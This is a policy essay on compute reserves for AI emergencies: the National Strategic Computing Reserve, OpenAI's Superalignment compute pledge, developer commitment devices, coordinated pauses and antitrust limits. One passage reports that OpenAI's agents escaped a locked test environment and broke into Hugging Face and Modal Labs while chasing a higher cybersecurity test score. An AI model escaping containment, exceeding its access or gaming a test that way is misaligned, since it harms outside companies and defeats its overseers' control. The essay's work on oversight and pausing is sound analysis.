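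Nobody knows how much computer time the consortium used, because it had no common accounting system. The 600 petaflops figure is the capacity of the members' machines, not the amount they lent. In mid-2020 a scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory told DCD that COVID-19 projects had received hundreds of thousands of node-hours since February on Summit, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Summit had 4,608 nodes, so even a million node-hours would have been about 6% of its time from February through June. The consortium is good evidence that owners will quickly lend some capacity in an emergency that everyone recognizes, but much weaker evidence that they would give up a fifth of their machines for two weeks.

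### The 2021 blueprint

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wanted a reserve modeled partly on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. To avoid improvising during an emergency, government agencies, universities and companies would sign agreements beforehand covering the machines they would lend and any payment for them.

A program office would recruit these providers, write the criteria for starting and ending an activation, and keep staff ready to review proposals. It would run at least one exercise a year with the people who operate the machines and the emergency managers who would need them. A separate federal body would oversee the office and approve activations. If an emergency didn't fit the criteria, the office could still ask that body to activate the reserve.

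Like the independent panel in the draft contract, this separation prevents the office that wants the compute from approving its own request. But the blueprint leaves the office to write the criteria later and sets no deadline for the overseers to decide. If they took a week, they would use up half of a 14-day recall.

The reserve would also need to handle secret work. The consortium supported only open research that its users could publish, partly because it had no formal agreements about intellectual property. The council recognized that this was inadequate for cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure, but the blueprint would still have users submit a plan to release their data and code publicly. Investigators studying how a model breaks into hospital systems would need an exemption, because they shouldn't publish everything they find.

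### Paying for 20% more capacity

The blueprint estimates that the program office would cost $2 million a year, and the software connecting the different machines another $2 million. Hardware would cost more. The council judged that agencies would need 20% more capacity than they use in normal times, and put the yearly cost at 20% of what an agency spends on computing resources.

Under one option in the blueprint, the government would pay for additional capacity when a federally funded facility installs a new system. The facility could use that capacity for its own work between emergencies. In return, it would have to hand over a much larger part of the whole system during an emergency.

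Suppose a national laboratory plans to install 40,000 accelerators and the reserve pays for another 8,000. Renting the additional accelerators at $3 an hour each, as in the running example, would cost $210 million a year, though owning them might be cheaper. The laboratory's researchers would get about 70 million more accelerator-hours in a normal year. In a 14-day emergency, they would give up 20,000 accelerators, or 6.7 million accelerator-hours, and keep 28,000. They would have a reason to accept the arrangement because they would gain much more computing time over the year than they gave up, although a project with a deadline during the emergency could still suffer.

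The 20% figure has little support. The council attributed it to agencies' experience with "similar models" but didn't name the models or show a calculation. The right amount depends on how much compute an emergency would require and how much disruption the facility's researchers would tolerate.

### Could providers opt out?

Before writing the blueprint, the government asked the public how providers might opt in or out of lending their machines. It received seven responses, but the published summary records only one position on opting out. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which builds supercomputers, argued that a provider shouldn't be able to refuse if the reserve needed something the provider had. HPE also wanted providers to decide what and how much to contribute according to their own missions.

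The two positions are compatible if providers choose their contributions in advance and must then deliver them. The blueprint is less strict than this, suggesting incentives for federally funded providers to "opt in and to volunteer" part of their machines and requiring a firm commitment mainly in return for extra capacity.

A caller would prefer HPE's rule, because a provider that can refuse during an emergency is of little use in planning. But the rule would probably discourage some owners from joining. The COVID-19 consortium signed up many members in a few days partly because it asked them to promise little. A reserve could have two classes of provider, committed and volunteer. It would count only the committed providers when planning for an emergency, and anything the volunteers offered would be extra.

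### The 2024 exercise

On August 21, 2024, the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, brought together 20 experts to discuss how the reserve might work in two disasters, a large leak of liquefied natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State. The group considered the eruption at one week and again at six months. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) found that a lack of legal authority would be a major obstacle to agencies taking part.

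Participants thought agencies could solve the technical problems of working together fairly quickly. Getting permission to share resources could take months, and might require new legislation or an order from the executive branch, even in a crisis. Their notes give some examples:

- NASA would need emergency authority to let people who weren't already in its systems use its resources.
- The Defense Department's supercomputers were open only to its own users with security clearances.
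- Some facilities would have to change their governing documents to make emergency response part of their mission.
- Agencies would need authority to move emergency work ahead of their existing jobs.

The participants mostly worked in government computing, and nobody at the exercise tried to move a real job. A lawyer might find that existing laws already allow some of these things. The participants' views are still a good guide to what would happen on the first day, because an official who doubts that a transfer is legal will probably wait for advice.

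The participants also couldn't say how serious a disaster should be before the reserve was activated, or whether it should support long-term research or immediate decisions such as planning evacuation routes. Whether it is for research or immediate decisions matters for AI incidents, because an agency trying to stop an attack probably can't wait three days for a review, as a researcher can.

They agreed that the reserve should wind down gradually and tell its users from the start that support would be temporary. The consortium hadn't needed a plan for winding down because applications dwindled as the crisis went on. If the machines came from paying customers, the owners would want a firm end date.

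### What became of the reserve

The government set up a pilot office for the reserve within NITRD, a program that coordinates federal research on computing. NITRD's April 2025 staff list included a program manager for the office. In March 2025, researchers, officials and company representatives had met to discuss how computing could support decisions in emergencies. The DECIDE workshop (2025) report concluded that there was "a clear need to create and establish" the reserve, so the reserve evidently didn't exist yet. The report recommended exercises about twice a year, permanent teams with funding for several years, and an organization to coordinate the work.

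In February 2026 NITRD still described the pilot office as an initiative to "envision a pathway" to rapid computing access. The latest activity on the office's page was the March 2025 workshop. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May, doesn't list the reserve in its table of contents or its abbreviations. The office may still be working without publicizing it, but an agency facing an emergency in 2026 couldn't have relied on it for computers.

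### Three ways to hold a reserve

The government could own the machines, pay commercial clouds for the right to use theirs in an emergency, or ask for volunteers to provide them. The costs below are for 20,000 accelerators and use the earlier assumptions.

| Form | Yearly cost before any emergency | Use between emergencies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned machines | About $210 million under the 20% plan | Government and academic research | Existing rules and software may exclude the emergency user |
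| Paid claims on commercial clouds | $4 million to $106 million | The holders' own work | Holders may fail to deliver |
| Volunteers | Almost nothing | The owners' own work | Owners can refuse |

The $210 million overstates the cost of readiness because it also pays for a great deal of research. If the government would have funded that research anyway, the reserve adds little to its spending, and the main drawback is the disruption during an emergency. Otherwise, a paid claim is much cheaper. Ownership also helps if the emergency is an attack on a cloud company, since a government laboratory with its own machines and network might still be working. But HPE warned in the consultation that an emergency could disrupt the reserve's resources too.

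The 2021 Scientific American opinion article *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve* compares the proposal to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, but the comparison is misleading on cost. Oil can be stored for years, while an accelerator loses the value of every hour it sits unused and is soon out of date. A computing reserve therefore has to be in regular use to be affordable, which means some users have to lose access in an emergency.

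Volunteers can still provide a useful amount of compute. In 2020 Google offered researchers $20 million of cloud credits, almost exactly the rent on the 20,000 accelerators for 14 days. But the companies that lent machines for COVID-19 research had no commercial interest in the virus. After an incident involving a frontier model, the likely donors would include the developer's competitors and suppliers, who might help gladly or might want to see the model before agreeing. Compute was also very scarce for much of 2026, so a donation could have meant turning away paying customers.

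### Existing national facilities

Some governments already give certain users priority on public machines. In November 2023 the British government promised its AI safety researchers, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of national supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators. That is enough for a lot of safety testing, but only about a quarter of the size of the recall in the running example. In an emergency, a 2021 EU regulation lets the European Commission request direct use of the EU's share of time on jointly funded supercomputers.

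The National AI Research Resource is the closest American equivalent to the consortium's application system. It gives researchers access to computing from public and private partners. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. NSF later added Voltage Park, a company that rents out AI chips. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported that NSF was making the program permanent and opening an operations center to coordinate its partners.

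NSF could add an emergency track to this program. The program already works with private suppliers, and the consortium's organizers considered using an existing system critical to moving quickly. NSF would still need firm commitments from the partners, because a company that donates computing time for research hasn't necessarily agreed to interrupt a customer's work.

Governments are also planning more public compute. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, recommended expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. It argued that the government could quickly direct compute to national priorities if the public sector owned or allocated it. In the United States, the Energy Department has a $5 billion AI program called the Genesis Mission, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). The department's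 nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), announced two new supercomputers for Los Alamos that will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

These plans are mainly for research and defense, not for an emergency reserve. But a government can write emergency terms into a purchase or funding agreement much more easily before researchers have been promised computing time than after. The terms could require the operator to keep emergency accounts ready, take part in yearly exercises and be able to pause ordinary jobs.

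### Could a research supercomputer handle a frontier AI incident?

Some government machines are large enough to serve as a reserve. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 accelerators with very fast connections between them, which would suit investigators who wanted to retrain a dangerous model. It is also a classified machine in a guarded laboratory, so the model is less likely to be stolen there than at a university with many outside users.

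Its accelerators come from AMD, however, so a model built for other chips would need adapting first. Models that already run on Nvidia hardware should be easier to run on the new Los Alamos machines. The engineers who best understand the model work for its developer and may not have security clearances. A laboratory that waited until an incident to adapt the model and get the engineers cleared could easily lose the first week or two.

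Investigators would also need the model. If anyone can download its weights, a laboratory can start without the developer's help, and a public machine would be particularly useful because there may be no single company responsible for the investigation. If the weights are secret, the developer has to hand them over, and the second copy gives thieves another target. Giving government evaluators part of the developer's own cluster would usually be safer and faster for a short investigation. A public machine makes more sense when the evaluators distrust the developer or the incident has damaged the developer's systems.

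Research supercomputers are much less suitable for running a model that hospitals and power companies urgently need. They typically run large jobs from a queue, but these users would send many small requests and expect answers within seconds. During the emergency, the operator would have to build a public service, protect patient data and support thousands of new users, whereas the model's developer and its cloud providers already do this work.

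A government that wanted to use its supercomputers for AI incidents could first practice with a model that is free to download. Once a year, a laboratory could pause some of its ordinary jobs, load the model on several thousand accelerators and have outside evaluators run a standard set of tests. This would show how long it takes to adapt the software and whether the agency has the legal authority to let the evaluators in. Participants in the 2024 exercise could only discuss those problems.

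## Can a developer bind itself to give compute to safety work?

Evaluators who test a dangerous model on its developer's cluster depend on the developer to give them compute. A developer can bind itself to do so, but only by giving someone outside the company the power to take chips or money if it fails to deliver. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of its compute to safety research, but it gave no outsider that power, and the team it set up for the work reportedly never received close to that share.

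### The commitment problem

A promise to give up compute later costs nothing on the day a developer makes it. Suppose the developer in the running example promises to turn over 20,000 of its 100,000 accelerators for 14 days if a test reveals an alarming ability in one of its models. Keeping the promise costs $60.5 million if each chip would otherwise do work worth $9 an hour, and $363 million if each would run frontier inference worth $54 an hour. The higher cost is more likely, because a model with alarming new abilities is probably also one that customers want and rivals are about to match. A developer that made the promise sincerely may therefore still want to break it, which economists call a commitment problem.

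Under the draft recall contract, the government agency could demand damages from a holder that kept its chips. A developer that makes a promise only to the public both holds the chips and decides when to recall them, so it can conclude that the time hasn't come or that fewer chips are enough.

Competition gives a developer a respectable reason not to give up compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is some reason not to stop all development alone, but a much weaker reason not to give up a small share of compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute had tripled every year. At that rate, losing 5% of its compute would set a developer back by about 17 days of growth, and losing 25% would set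 it back by about three months.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to research how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet," but also said it expected "many teams to contribute."

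Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to 20% of OpenAI's compute, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The team's compute came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

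The team lasted ten months. Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike, had voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it compute, though one source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman.

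Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to the story, but several accounts that agree with Leike's public statement are good evidence that the team got far less compute than it expected. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because one source said OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

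A developer could meet such a pledge with a very small share of its compute by waiting until the fourth year. If its compute triples every year, it has at least 27 times as much in the fourth year as when it made the promise. Even if it owed 20% of the original amount for each of the four years, it could deliver all of it in the final year with less than 3% of its compute. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, so it could in principle still do this.

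In 2024 US senators asked OpenAI, in the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, what steps it was taking to dedicate the pledged 20% or, if it wasn't doing so, what share safety research received. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported, and Altman posted that the promise applied to "safety efforts across the entire company." The original announcement partly supports Altman, since it mentions many teams. But it also describes the superintelligence work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. Counting all of that existing work toward the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep.

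### What developers promised by late 2026

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, doesn't set aside any share of compute for safety. It makes one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carrying out the policy. An earlier version mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation, the part of testing that finds out what a model can be made to do. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort an attacker might make, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. That is a fair reason, since 1% could be too much for one model and too little for another. But the new requirement is harder to audit than the 1% figure, because nobody can measure a hypothetical attacker's effort.

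The promises most relevant to urgent testing concern delay. Anthropic's old policy included a commitment to pause development, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now promises to delay a model that could largely automate AI research in two situations. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all its competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A delay would free some compute, but the policy doesn't reserve any of it for evaluators.

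Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers documents but does not promise them compute. At least one reviewer must see a nearly complete version of a report on the company's risks if the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve them.

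Some outsiders already test Anthropic's models as well as reading its reports. METR, a research group that tests AI models, published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report in October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in September that the company was giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such evaluators, including what access they need and who should fund them. The proposal could easily also cover how much compute they need.

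Anthropic can change its policy with the approval of its board, which must consult the trust. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, mostly to adjust or clarify it. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of public goals, is even less binding. In May, Anthropic postponed a stage of its research into extreme security by four and a half months to free resources for other security work. It reported in October that it had broadly achieved what it had postponed. Anthropic disclosed the delay, which may well have been sensible, but nobody outside the company could have prevented it.

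Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. The outside reviews partly answer this objection because reviewers can disagree in public, though they can't reallocate any compute.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary. He also wrote that voluntary frameworks should become required safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He didn't propose reserving a share of compute for safety work.

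Outsiders can't easily find out what share of their compute developers already give to safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but an auditor couldn't convert that into a number of accelerators. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimates safety's share of published research by using a language model to classify the titles of papers and posts. This is a weak guide to compute, because a safety paper may need anywhere from no accelerators to thousands.

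### A minimum share for safety research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government require frontier companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research or donate it to safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5% and later rise to about 25%. Another rule would reserve much of the remaining compute for serving outside customers.

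This minimum would grow with the company, unlike OpenAI's pledge, which covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. At the end of 2025, 5% of OpenAI's compute would have been about 87,000 H100-equivalents, and 25% about 436,000.

A regulator would struggle to decide which research counts as safety research. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique that trains models on people's judgments of their answers, was also key to building the first AI assistants. Many of a company's experiments would serve both safety and general AI progress, and the company would know far more than the regulator about their purpose.

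The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of everything they run on the reserved compute, and most of the code. A company that used that compute to improve its products would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would have full records of the work, but they would mainly have to check that the company had published it. Companies could get approval beforehand to withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions.

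The group developed its proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. It is unsure how much publication to require, because a company that feared leaks might keep its production code out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. It chose a low starting point of 5% so that little would be lost even if companies effectively used all of it to improve capabilities. In its forecasts, it assumes that 25% for safety would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% devoted directly to capabilities.

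The AI Futures Project also doubts that a constant share is the best way to slow development, because most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. It would prefer limits on each company's assessed risk, if governments could find assessors who could estimate it reliably. In the meantime, it recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%, partly to work out the publication rules.

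Publishing its results wouldn't stop a company from meeting the minimum with work that uses a lot of compute but has little value. It could run the same large experiment ten times and publish all ten results. Letting outside researchers choose some of the experiments would make this harder.

A safety minimum would also provide compute for emergencies. Researchers could switch the chips reserved for safety work to urgent tests without handing them over to a new user. In the 100,000-accelerator cluster, a 5% minimum would supply 5,000 accelerators and a 25% minimum would supply 25,000, so only the 25% minimum would cover a recall of 20,000. The publication rule would need an exception for urgent tests, because their results might show people how to misuse the model.

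### Making a promise harder to break

A developer can give outsiders some power over its compute without waiting for a law. The table compares four mechanisms it could adopt voluntarily and one that needs legislation.

| Device | Who could enforce it | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with an outside beneficiary, such as a university | The beneficiary, in court | Delay, supply unsuitable chips, or press the beneficiary to waive its rights |
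| Money held in escrow | The escrow agent, by paying the money to somebody else | Forfeit the money and keep the chips |
| Trigger pulled by an independent evaluator | The evaluator, if the cloud provider must act on its finding | Withhold the model or information the evaluator needs |
| Logged use open to audit | Auditors, by exposing a shortfall | Mislabel jobs, or leave out compute it rents elsewhere |
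| Legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework | The government | Write a vague framework |

OpenAI's Superalignment team could only ask for compute, and the executives it asked were also responsible for the company's other research. An outside beneficiary could sue, but a court might take months, and a research group that relies on the developer for access to its models may not want a fight. Anthropic avoids reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and the same rule would help a developer choose a beneficiary. The developer could also pay for accelerators that the beneficiary rents in its own name, so the beneficiary wouldn't need to sue for them.

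A developer could deposit money with an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds it until somebody meets an agreed condition. To deter the developer from breaking its promise, the deposit would have to exceed what the developer would gain by keeping its chips, which is $363 million if the chips are running frontier inference. If the developer could earn five percentage points more by investing that money elsewhere, the deposit would cost it about $18 million a year. Like fixed damages, a fixed deposit may be too small in a shortage.

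Contracts and escrow both require somebody to decide when the compute is due. An evaluator who works inside the company would hear about an alarming internal model sooner than one who waits for a report. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access as one of them. Because evaluators can raise false alarms, the amount of compute one evaluator can order could be limited to 2,000 accelerators for two days, which would cost the developer at most $5.2 million at $54 per accelerator-hour. A larger order would need a second evaluator's agreement.

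Auditors need records of what each job was for and how many accelerator-hours it used. Anthropic aims to have centralized records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, mainly to detect theft, sabotage and other misconduct. Auditors could use these records to measure safety compute, but they would also have to know the company's total compute. Anthropic rents compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so each supplier would have to confirm how much it had provided.

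Employees who are free to speak may report false labels that an auditor misses. When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, former employees could lose their vested equity under its exit agreements if they criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing its paperwork. Anthropic's current policy rules out agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

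California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. At $3 per accelerator-hour, that sum would rent 20,000 accelerators for less than 17 hours. If a developer has promised only "sufficient resources", it would also be hard to prove that it broke the promise. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in documents separate from its voluntary policy, so the state may not be able to enforce everything in that policy.

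A law could instead require each framework to state a share of compute for safety and an amount for urgent tests. In its June proposal for federal rules, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who annually either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Those thresholds would exempt small companies, for which a fixed share of compute could be a serious burden.

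The developer could combine several of these devices on the 100,000-accelerator cluster. It could pay $131 million a year for 5,000 accelerators that a university rents in its own name for safety research. It could also authorize the cloud provider to give evaluators another 15,000 for 14 days when an independent evaluator orders it, and put $272 million in escrow in case it obstructs the evaluators. Unlike the one-year recall contract, the agreement should last several years, because a safety promise has to hold after the developer's needs change. Few developers would accept such terms for that long unless their competitors did too.

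## Could compute contracts and laws carry a coordinated pause?

A coordinated pause would make it easier for a developer to give up compute, because its competitors would have to do the same. Compute contracts could help enforce a pause, because a cloud provider can stop a large training run on its machines without the tenant's help. But these contracts would cover only about half of the compute the five largest developers use, since most of the rest is on chips that the developers or their parent companies own. Competitors that agreed to stop work might also break antitrust law. A law requiring developers to use most of their compute to serve customers would avoid both problems, but it would need auditors inside the companies.

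### Calls to slow down in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

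A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it ever became necessary. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI also backed the effort. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it.

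Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress immediately. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. In a November essay, he still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposed a legal speed limit that would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

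Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, which cites Reuters. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

In September, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. He argued that product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also said that fears about AI were becoming "a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

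Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation also draws accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping rules for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because large developers can afford audits that small ones can't, and a rule that slowed everyone equally would tend to keep the leader in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared Amodei's worry about commercial incentives but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training is some evidence that it is sincere, though outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November anyway.

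Sacks's alternative, slowing down alone, works for short periods, since both OpenAI and Anthropic did it in 2026, but it has a poor record for longer ones. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. None did, because none could be confident that the others would follow, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

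### A pause after a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is the most detailed plan for making developers stop together. It proposes that when one developer gets a dangerous result, the others should pause similar work. The table lists the plan's five steps and what a clause in a compute contract could contribute to each.

| Step | What happens | What a compute clause could do |
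|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities | Reserve accelerators for the tests |
| Individual pause | If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and stops publishing related research | Let the cloud provider stop large training runs |
| Coordinated pause | Other developers learn of the failure and pause the same kinds of work | Let the provider stop their large training runs too |
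| Investigation | The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards | Give investigators more accelerators |
| Resumption | Developers restart once they meet agreed safety thresholds | Restore access when an auditor approves |

A compute clause would be most useful for the coordinated pause, because a developer whose own models have passed their tests has the least reason to stop. The clause would cover only part of what the pause requires of developers, since a cloud provider can't prevent a company from publishing research.

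Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, each sign a contract with the same auditor, or pause because a law requires it. They think the shared auditor best balances what is desirable with what developers might accept, and they want legal requirements eventually. Under any of the contracts, a developer could keep training and pay the penalty, as a holder could under the draft recall contract. A cloud provider with the right to stop the run would remove that choice, and Alaga and Schuett suggest that providers could add this right to their terms of service.

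Suppose the developer renting the 100,000-accelerator cluster accepts such a clause. When the auditor reports a failed test, the provider must stop any training run on more than 5,000 accelerators for up to 90 days. The developer keeps its chips and continues to pay rent, which comes to $648 million over 90 days. If half the chips were serving customers and the other half sat idle, the idle half would account for $324 million of that, 16 times the rent on the chips in a 14-day recall. Developers would therefore want other work ready for those chips, and Alaga and Schuett recommend planning it in advance.

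The trigger could be the amount of compute used in training instead of a failed test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing any training run above a set number of calculations, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. A cloud provider could apply such a limit without judging whether a model is dangerous. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed limit would soon be too high. The paper proposes that experts revise it regularly, guided by tests of models' general abilities.

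### Cloud providers as enforcers

Cloud providers already have most of the technical means to enforce a pause on large training runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judged that providers could probably use data they already collect to distinguish large-scale pretraining from large-scale inference and to estimate how much compute each job used. Providers can also easily cut off a customer's account or, less drastically, turn off one job or reduce the number of chips available to the customer.

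Providers know much less about what a job is for. Heim and colleagues found that a provider couldn't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Providers would therefore struggle to enforce Amodei's proposed wait, which restricts the use of a new model for research. They could also mistake reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, for inference. Evaluators working inside the developer could more easily check how a new model is being used and whether a job is training or inference.

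A developer could also split its training among several providers so that none of them saw a run above the limit. Heim and colleagues recommend standard reports that can be added up across providers. Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors and might gain from stopping its work, so the order to stop should come from an auditor or a regulator.

### A minimum share for outside customers

A government could limit the compute available for research, rather than stop particular training runs, by requiring developers to use a set share of their compute to serve customers. In its August 2026 proposals, the AI Futures Project suggested that frontier companies use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers. Combined with the proposed 25% minimum for safety research, this would leave at most 5% for everything else. In the 100,000-accelerator cluster, 70,000 accelerators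 would serve customers, 25,000 would do safety research and 5,000 would be left to improve the company's models.

A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause. The company could run its existing models for customers, but any accelerators it couldn't use that way would have to sit idle. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow some training to resume, and thinks the government could impose it with little preparation.

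Developers that moved chips from research to customers would keep their revenue and might increase it. This matters to a company like Anthropic, which owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not it trains anything. The move is also quick, since the chips stay with the same developer. But the extra revenue is uncertain. Compute was scarce for most of 2026, so many customers would probably have bought more, but prices would fall if every developer offered more at once.

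The 70% minimum would have a modest effect by itself. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference. If nearly all of that served customers, the rule would have cut the remaining compute from about half of the total to 30%, a reduction of two-fifths. But OpenAI's compute has tripled every year, and at that rate its research compute would return to its earlier level in under six months. If only 5% were left for ordinary research, recovery would take about two years. The AI Futures Project also wants the government to measure how fast models are improving and adjust the shares to match.

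Companies could still prepare for the day the rule ended. Before a pause began, a company could use its chips to generate a large stock of training data. During the pause, it could sell inference to another firm that generated data and sold it back. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers. These promises wouldn't cover data a company had already stockpiled. Engineers would also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, so the same chips could do more work by the end of the pause.

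Somebody would have to check that the outside customers were real. A cloud provider might see that a cluster was running inference without knowing whether the requests came from hospitals or from the developer's own AI agents doing research. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee, so they could compare the company's claims with its internal records. It thinks harsh penalties and interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if auditors weren't available. Devices that monitor network traffic could provide another check, but they might expose customers' private data.

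The rule would also have to count only inference. If renting out chips counted, SpaceX could satisfy it by leasing accelerators to Anthropic, which could use them to train a model.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead warns that a court might put a pause in this category because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

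Safety might not be an adequate defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that followed a failed test, since AI could cause catastrophic harm to people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state lawsuits that federal officials couldn't prevent.

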